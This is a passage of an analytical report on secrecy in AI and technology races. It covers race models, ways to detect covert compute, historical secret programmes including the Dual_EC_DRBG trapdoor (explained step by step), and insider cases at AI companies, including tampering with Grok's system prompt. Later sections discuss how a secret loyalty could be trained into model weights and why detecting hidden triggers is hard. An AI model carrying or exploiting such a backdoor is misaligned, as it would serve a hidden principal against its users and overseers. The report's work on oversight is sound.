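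Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for a race between two states. In their version the state with the lower score can still get lucky. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability:

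exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that ignorance of everyone's capability, including one's own, was never more dangerous than private information. But whether public information was safer than private information depended on *m*. In their plotted example, which had high enmity, public information was more dangerous when *m* was above about 6 and safer below that. If luck matters a lot, two states that know they are equally capable gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

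This makes the argument for secrecy much weaker, because it now depends on *m*, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is high when people expect quick progress and know what steps remain, as American and British officials increasingly did about the atomic bomb by 1942. If so, *m* would probably rise as a race nears its end, and publishing each side's progress could go from helpful to harmful.

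They also give historical examples. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, seeing that its rival was slightly ahead, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. But secrecy made the missile race worse. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", American planners believed their country was far behind, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union four. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit, and the missile case is as much about a bluff as about secrecy.

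### Which assumptions matter most

In both models, each increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. If some safety work also makes a product better, as it may when customers want a reliable AI system, developers have less to gain by skipping it. The models also have a single finish line, whereas AI companies release one system after another. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, and found that this made the race more dangerous. Each side then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

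A larger gap between the leader and the laggard can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard may gamble, but reduces it when enmity is low.

Perhaps the most important omission from these models is bargaining. Competitors can learn about each other's capability, but they can't make a verifiable agreement to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. The models also leave out regulators. A company could hide its progress from competitors while showing it to a government inspector, so the results give no reason to hide a project from oversight.

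### Whether outsiders could find a hidden AI project

An agreement to slow down would achieve little if one side could keep building in secret. Large projects leave physical traces. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database, estimates the computing power, electricity use and cost of the largest AI sites from satellite images and permits. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers also use land-use maps, and infer computing power from the cooling equipment visible from above. These methods work well on companies that aren't trying very hard to hide. But a government could put a data centre underground or inside an existing factory, and it controls its own permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one check among several.

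Electricity use is harder to disguise at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that uses 7.4 gigawatts at one site, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. A covert project would probably be smaller and could use several sites.

Chips may be the best thing to track, because so few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The most detailed estimates of what could still go missing come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its Plan A relies on the United States and China agreeing to inspect each other's data centres.

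Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group estimates inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the size of the buildings that hold them. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a July 2026 interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly puts about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare.

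The missing 1% or so is still a lot of hardware. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the group's estimate, with 80% confidence, that a Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Actual H100s draw about 700 watts each, so the chips alone would need around a gigawatt, which might later reveal the project. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing.

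The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would probably fail anyway. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a state with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On its blog, the group puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough at less than 10%. Because that figure combines two conditions, it does not imply a 90% chance of detection. A project with an even chance of staying hidden and a one-in-six chance of being fast enough would also fall below 10%. One reader objected that a state might cheat even without hope of winning, since the agreement would slow its rival. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

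All these estimates assume inspections that no treaty yet requires. The estimates may also become less reassuring with time. Alexander argues that if better chips and methods eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment, no agreement could rule out a few hidden machines.

Staff might also reveal a covert project. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what developers do, but the published estimates of hidden computing power include no comparable figure for leaks. Grimes's formula can't supply one, because its estimate of the chance that a covert project with 1,000 knowing participants leaks within ten years ranges from 4% to 89%, depending on which of his cases one trusts.

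An insider at a frontier developer could carry out a secret training run in a known building, on hardware the company has declared, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. To detect it, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that this could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would install monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, trusted by both sides, that could check sensitive records without revealing them. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

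## Secret programmes that later came to light

In four well-documented cases, a state secretly funded or directed a technology. The cases are Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines; Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers; the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; and Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that posed as a civilian drug company. Crypto AG had a visible factory, a sales force and, over the years, more than 120 governments as customers. It hid only its owners and a weakness in its products, which satellite images and chip records would not have revealed.

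### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, made a fortune selling a portable cipher machine to the US Army in the Second World War and opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, he informally agreed in the 1950s with his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, to keep his best machines from certain countries. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing and paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales, plus $75,000 a year as a consultant.

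In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, each taking half the shares. (Accounts put the dollar price at between $5.75 million and $7 million.) They used a German trust company and a Liechtenstein law firm as cover. The law firm didn't know that the BND was the buyer, and the trust company didn't know about the CIA.

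Ownership gave the two agencies control over the machines' encryption methods. Electronic cipher machines of the period scrambled a message by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits from a shift register. This is a row of bits that moves along one place at each step, releases the bit at the end, and fills the gap by adding together bits from chosen positions. A poor choice of positions makes the stream easier to predict. Peter Jenks of the US National Security Agency (NSA) found a design whose output looked random but that the NSA could break. The cipher was just weak enough to be broken by someone who knew its design and had powerful computers. With one known exception, the machines did not secretly transmit their keys.

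By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the coded messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG. The original plan was to sell secure machines to all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland. But the NSA kept taking allies such as Italy, Spain and Turkey off the list, over the BND's objections.

Very few people at the company knew about the operation. Greg Miller of the Washington Post, who obtained a secret CIA history of it, said in NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets* that usually only one or two knew, the chief executive and perhaps a board member. Crypto Museum names several others who knew at various times, including two heads of research. Few people in Washington knew either. Dover and Aldrich report in *Cryptography and the Global South* that the Secretary of State was the one person at the State Department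 with clearance to learn the operation's workings.

The company's own engineers were the most persistent threat to the secret, because they kept repairing the flaws. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, strengthened a voice encryptor that the Syrian army used, and the NSA lost access to Syrian traffic. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in March 1977. The NSA opposed this because it thought an angry former employee would be more dangerous than a disobedient one. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and had left for reasons of conscience.)

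Wagner then hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom the NSA considered too bright for the job. She soon broke the company's newest cipher and designed a machine whose messages the NSA couldn't read. The company had made 50 of these machines before the agency could supply a weaker chip. Caflisch told Miller that managers kept turning down proposals to fix the products, and that her discomfort was one reason she eventually left.

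The agencies responded by recruiting Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the staff would trust. He stayed for 15 years, replacing his colleagues' strong ciphers with weak ones and inventing reasons for the changes. He also reassured customers. When Argentine officials complained after the Falklands War of 1982 that their enemies had read their messages, he told them that only an old voice scrambler had failed, and Argentina kept buying.

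Parts of the operation became public long before it ended. Friedman had left his letters to a library, where the biographer Ronald Clark found hints of the arrangement in the 1970s. In 1982 the journalist James Bamford named Crypto AG in a book about the NSA. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. Bühler did not know the machines were rigged. The BND paid $1 million to get him out, the company fired him soon afterwards, and he took his suspicions to the press. The affair helped persuade the Germans to sell their half to the CIA, which became sole owner in 1994. The Baltimore Sun published a detailed and largely correct account in December 1995, but the CIA kept the company until 2018.

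The Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 but had to give up without establishing who owned it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had had reliable information about the owners since autumn 1993 and had kept it from ministers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary with further details from the inquiry, adds that only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew.

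Full proof emerged because the spies were proud of their work and recorded it. Dover and Aldrich trace the decision to a reunion of American and German veterans in Berlin in 1999, where some of them resolved to document what they had achieved. The CIA wrote a 96-page summary and gave it an artificially low classification so that the agency could share it with the BND. German television journalists obtained the summary and the BND's reply, and published the story with American and Swiss colleagues in February 2020. Swissinfo observed that the governments that had been spied on stayed particularly quiet, since commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

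### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the standards agency NIST approved four methods of generating such numbers. The NSA had pushed for one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

The method relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and at each step it does two things:

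1. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s*, and the horizontal coordinate of that result becomes the new *s*.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. An eavesdropper needs *d* for the attack, which starts by taking one output and trying all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. This gives a short list of candidates for the point *sQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which contains the next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate is right, and from then on the eavesdropper can predict everything the generator produces.

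In January 2005 the cryptographers Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, applied for a patent that described such a trapdoor and ways to avoid it. Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated the attack at a conference in August 2007, using points they had chosen themselves. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d* for the official points, because nobody outside the agency could tell whether it did. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years.

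The security company RSA made this generator the default in its widely used BSAFE toolkit, although few programmers would have chosen one so slow. In December 2013 Reuters reported that RSA had done so under a secret $10 million contract with the NSA, worth more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Former employees told Reuters that the deal had raised no alarm because business managers had handled it instead of technical staff. RSA denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

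In September 2013 the New York Times reported that internal NSA memos, leaked to journalists by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has published *d*, so there is still no mathematical proof, but few cryptographers doubt the explanation.

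Unknown intruders also exploited the weakness in network equipment made by Juniper Networks, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own version of *Q*. In 2012 they changed *Q* in Juniper's source code, presumably to a point whose *d* they knew, and could then decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper noticed only in December 2015. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the attack in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016).

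### The Manhattan Project

From 1942 to 1945 the US Army spent about $2 billion building atomic bombs, with British help. Most of the nearly 129,000 people who worked on the project at its peak did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on machines without knowing that the machines separated uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called this compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962).

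Secrecy made work on the atomic bomb more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975) that a colleague visiting Oak Ridge found workers handling enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them what the material was for, so they didn't know that water makes such an accident more likely. The scientists at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety until the Army let Feynman explain the danger.

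Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. Officials hid the money in the War Department's budget and at first told no legislators what it was for. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending began asking about one of the plants in June 1943, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to stop, and he did. During 1944 Stimson and his colleagues briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the funding approved without debate. Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

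Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at 18, independently did the same, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American one. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found references to him in wartime Soviet cables. Hall never faced trial, and the public learned his name only in the 1990s. Compartmentalisation could do little to stop Fuchs and Hall, because both had clearance and needed the information they stole for their work.

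Some Manhattan Project scientists objected. Joseph Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 once it was clear that Germany was not close to building one. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, collected 70 signatures in July 1945 on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms. The petition went through official channels, as secrecy rules required, and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. The government announced the project that same day and published a technical history within a week.

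### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. The next year its leaders created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medicines. It did make some, but its main purpose was to develop weapons for the military, including strains of plague that resist antibiotics. At its height it employed more than 30,000 people.

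*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the layers of deception that hid the Soviet programme. Outsiders and junior staff heard that the institutes did ordinary biotechnology. More trusted employees heard a second cover story, that the institutes did secret work to defend against a biological attack. Only those with the highest access knew that the Soviet Union was making weapons.

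The buildings were visible, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British inspectors visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts continued to hide the programme's purpose. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end. Later that year Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek and supplied much of the detail about the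 programme. Biopreparat's weapons work seems to have ended, but the US State Department still believes that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Hidden interest | What it changed | How many knew | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA and BND, then the CIA alone | Cipher machines had weaknesses that the owners could exploit | Usually one or two people at the company, plus some officials in several countries | 48 years of secret ownership (1970–2018) | New technology made it less useful. Journalists exposed it two years later |
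| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA, according to press reports | An official standard contained a likely trapdoor | Unknown | About seven years as a standard (2006–2013) | Snowden's documents |
| Manhattan Project | US Army, with Britain | Whole towns and industries worked on a bomb | No reliable count, but a small minority of the staff | Three years (1942–1945) | The government announced it after using the bomb |
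| Biopreparat | Soviet military | Civilian laboratories developed weapons | Unknown, but far fewer than its 30,000 employees | About 19 years (1973–1992) | Defectors and the fall of the Soviet Union |

Of the two shortest entries, the Manhattan Project was secret only until the bomb was ready for use, whereas the NSA would presumably have kept its trapdoor for as long as it worked.

### Whether the secrecy was justified

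People who ran or benefited from these programmes have defended them openly. Philippe Bauer, a member of the Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG, told reporters that the intelligence had been "a service to our country", according to Swissinfo. Bernd Schmidbauer, who oversaw the German intelligence services in the 1990s, said the operation had made the world a little safer. American officials answered the 2013 disclosures by saying that the intelligence community "would not be doing its job if we did not try to counter" adversaries' use of encryption.

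Crypto AG's machines helped American intelligence follow Egypt's side of the Camp David peace talks in 1978 and, in 1988, read 80–90% of the Iranian messages it intercepted. Neither would have been possible if customers had known who owned the company.

The operation largely harmed people who had no say in it. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring ask what duty of care the agencies owed to employees like Bühler, whom they sent into danger without telling them why it was dangerous. Miller points out that South American dictatorships used the machines to coordinate the hunt for dissidents, so American officials probably knew a lot about the killings. He found little evidence that the officials tried to stop or expose them. Dover and Aldrich object to the arrangement as a kind of colonialism, in which poorer countries paid millions of dollars for machines that let the agencies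 steal their secrets.

Groves had a better case for secrecy, because the United States was at war and had reason to fear a German bomb. But according to Robert Norris's biography, *Racing for the Bomb* (2002), Groves's security system was also meant to prevent interference by Congress and limit discussion of whether to use the bomb. Those aims were unrelated to the German threat and outlasted it.

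Soviet officials gave a similar reason for Biopreparat. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that his superiors insisted the Americans were secretly breaking the treaty too. Secrecy protected this false belief, and Alibek held it until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no such programme.

An operation may need to be secret from its targets without being secret from the officials responsible for it. The Swiss committee made roughly this distinction. It found that Swiss intelligence had acted legally in using Crypto AG jointly with the Americans, but that it was wrong to leave successive defence ministers uninformed about something so politically important.

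### What carries over to AI

Crypto AG's hundreds of employees didn't have to take part knowingly in the deception, because they built in good faith what a trusted expert had designed. Something similar could happen at an AI company if staff trained a model on data supplied by a respected colleague or an outside partner. RSA's case is an even closer parallel, since a paying customer seems to have influenced a default setting through managers who didn't understand what the setting did.

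Keeping the secret still took constant work, because each time a customer complained or an engineer made an improvement, the NSA had to design a new weakness that the next examination would miss. AI companies replace their models much more often than governments replaced cipher machines, so a plotter would have to plant a secret loyalty in each new model, risking discovery each time, unless each model passed it on to the next.

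Suspicion alone rarely ended these programmes. Crypto AG lasted 36 years after Bamford's book, and Dual_EC_DRBG lasted six years after a public demonstration of the attack. Exposing them took internal documents or a senior participant willing to talk. An AI company could probably explain away an odd bias in its model just as easily.

The technical comparison is less exact. Caflisch, Shumow and Ferguson could find flaws by reading an algorithm, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. On the other hand, using a weak cipher doesn't reveal its weakness, because the eavesdropper decrypts the messages elsewhere. A model that acts for a hidden principal has to take actions that its operators may record. Models that only write slightly insecure code would be harder to catch, and more like Crypto AG's machines.

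Juniper's experience should worry anyone tempted to put a backdoor into a model for a good cause, because the backdoor's trigger would work for whoever learned it, including a foreign spy inside the company.

The Manhattan Project is probably the least useful precedent, although proposals for a state-run AI project often borrow its name. Groves had wartime censorship, guarded towns and workers with few other places to take their knowledge. AI researchers can move to a competitor for more money, and the public already knows what they are trying to build. But a classified AI project could repeat the danger at Oak Ridge. If it kept its safety staff from learning what a model was for, they could miss hazards that would be obvious to someone who knew.

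Buyers can protect themselves to some extent. The Swiss committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to Switzerland's own government, partly because officials could inspect and even influence the designs. It concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But another Swiss manufacturer, which Swiss television later identified as Omnisec, also sold insecure devices to federal agencies, and the Defence Department learned of it only sometime between 2002 and 2008.

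## Court cases and incidents at AI companies

No recorded case at an AI company is as well documented as the Crypto AG operation. Of the five best-known insider cases at companies that train large models, only one has ended in a criminal conviction. In another, prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty. The rest are civil claims or a company's own account of what its staff did.

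### The theft of Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. His job let him read confidential documents about Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than a thousand files. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

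During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China. He did not tell Google about either. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

Google's monitoring flagged him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the copies. Google accepted his explanation. After he resigned later that month, the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of his own start-up. It then searched his old network records and found the earlier uploads.

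Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage charges in February 2025. His lawyers argued that the documents were hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count carries up to 15.

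A theft counts as economic espionage if the thief intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. A founder looking for state support can meet that test without having been recruited as a spy. Part of the evidence against Ding was his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure to match the rest of the world's.

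### An engineer leaving xAI for OpenAI

Xuechen Li, an early engineer at xAI, helped train its model, Grok. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, and copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal device three days before resigning. xAI said that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, but that a review of its security records revealed it about two weeks later. According to xAI, he then admitted to taking the files.

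In September 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor. Such an order protects a company while its case is pending and is not a finding of theft. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described what departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file a new one. It is much harder to prove that a new employer asked for files than that an employee took them.

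### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that he had no authority to enter meetings there. He worked on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, so his job may not have given him the information executives discussed.

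The FBI's affidavit relies heavily on AI chat records and footage from the building's cameras. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that about six weeks earlier he asked an AI agent inside OpenAI which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked for help building an audio recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card, and then a second and a third unit. The complaint does not charge his wife. Cameras recorded him near the room on ten days that month, but there was no camera inside the room when the device was installed.

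OpenAI and the FBI then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found a second recording board and took it. He later sent the company a list of stolen items that included sunglasses and a power bank but not the board.

The device, which OpenAI has called sophisticated, was built around a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, of a kind anyone can buy. When the company copied the memory card, nobody could recover or decrypt any of the files, so the card did not show whether the device had recorded anything.

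In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), these include dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from "throughout September 2026", many of which may contain trade secrets. But OpenAI believes the device was installed around September 28. If both are right, some of the recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation.

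Officials announcing the arrest described it in broader terms than the charge. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the local US attorney referred to people who "seek to steal our technology". Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he stole a secret or worked for anyone else. He is not charged with espionage, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly took model weights, source code or customer data.

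The suspicion that he was acting for a foreign party comes mainly from his contacts. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. His wife and son flew out of the country the day after his arrest, on tickets a Saudi military official paid for.

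His lawyers offered innocent explanations for much of this. They said he booked the family's original one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that his US citizenship interview was coming up. They also said the military official was his brother-in-law, who had used his own money, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026). The prosecutors' detention memo did not allege that Saudi officials directed the recording or received any of it. A job offer from abroad could explain why someone would want a rival's plans, but such an offer would also be unremarkable for a Saudi engineer at OpenAI.

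Alfozan's trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. The judge worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, according to Constantin (2026), *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. On November 24 a magistrate judge who had earlier held Alfozan as a flight risk agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over. The day after the magistrate judge's decision, prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as the hearing date.

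### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for what it called malicious interference with a research team's model training. Tian was a postgraduate student at Peking University, and his internship gave him access to the team's code and shared machines. The company said he had tampered with code that June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

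The story came out in October 2024 on social media, where some users said that Tian had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The next month it filed a civil suit against him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Tian had reportedly denied responsibility. In December, a paper on image generation with Tian as lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

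Sabotage can be hard to notice because failed training runs are common in research and engineers usually suspect a bug first. An anonymous online account described colleagues searching for the fault for weeks while the culprit attended their meetings. ByteDance has not confirmed that detail, but the dates it gave suggest that the interference lasted more than a few days.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

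Most chatbots receive a system prompt, written instructions from the company that the model reads before every conversation. Anyone who can edit that text can change the model's behaviour for all its users in minutes, without retraining it.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reversed the change.

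On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, such as ones about baseball. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

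Somebody wrote these instructions, whereas xAI said nobody had intended Grok 4's later tendency to look up Musk's opinions. The instructions are probably the closest public example of an insider steering a widely used model toward a political position. A more careful person could have told Grok to mention South Africa only when a user asked about it, and users might have taken the answers for the model's ordinary views.

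### How the cases came to light

| Company | What the person could reach | Kind of act | How it came to light | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Documents on chips and data centres | Theft | Monitoring flagged late uploads, then news of his start-up led to the rest | Convicted in January 2026 |
| xAI (files) | Confidential files of a team training Grok | Alleged theft | Security logs | Civil lawsuit, with a temporary order against him in 2025 |
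| OpenAI | The building, but not meetings in that room | Alleged eavesdropping | Staff found the device | Not-guilty plea, trial set for January 2027 |
| ByteDance | A research team's code and machines | Alleged sabotage | An internal investigation, then social media posts | Civil lawsuit |
| xAI (Grok) | Grok's system prompt | Tampering | Users noticed | Nobody publicly named |

Technical monitoring worked best against people who copied files, because copying leaves a record even if the person deletes part of it. At OpenAI, records helped to identify a suspect after staff had found the device. It is less clear why staff looked behind the television. Gioino asked the company whether Alfozan's questions to its internal agent had raised an alarm, but it had not answered when her article appeared. If nothing had raised an alarm, staff may have found the device by luck.

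Outsiders caught the changes to Grok because they could see the effects and get the model to print its instructions. Both methods would work less well if an insider had trained the same preference into the weights. In the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of finding hidden triggers are impractical for today's large language models. One approach looks for statistical oddities in the weights, but these become too faint to notice in very large models. The other works backwards to find the trigger, but there are too many possible texts to search.

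Even if someone found suspicious behaviour in a model, a court might struggle to decide who was to blame. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. A prosecutor would therefore need other evidence, such as messages or edited files, to show that a person had planted the behaviour. None of the five cases involves a secret loyalty trained into a model, but it is unclear how reassuring that is.

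The time it took to discover these acts is also a poor guide to how long an insider can stay hidden. xAI says it found the copied files in 17 days, whereas Google discovered Ding's uploads about 19 months after they began. An average would be too low, since an insider who can stay hidden for ten years would not yet be on the list.

### Leaders rarely appear as suspects

In all five cases, the company decided that someone below its top leadership had done wrong. It had the logs, and it chose whether to sue, call the FBI or publish an explanation. A chief executive would have little reason to investigate their own conduct in this way.

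The February change to Grok, an instruction that shielded Musk from criticism, could have come from an eager employee, as Babuschkin said, or from a manager who was never named. Babuschkin's account is plausible, because new staff do sometimes try to please the boss. But it was the company's own account, and xAI released no edit history or independent review that outsiders could use to check it. The short list of cases in which staff acted against their employers is therefore almost no evidence of how often leaders use staff to act against the public.

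### Hiring from intelligence agencies

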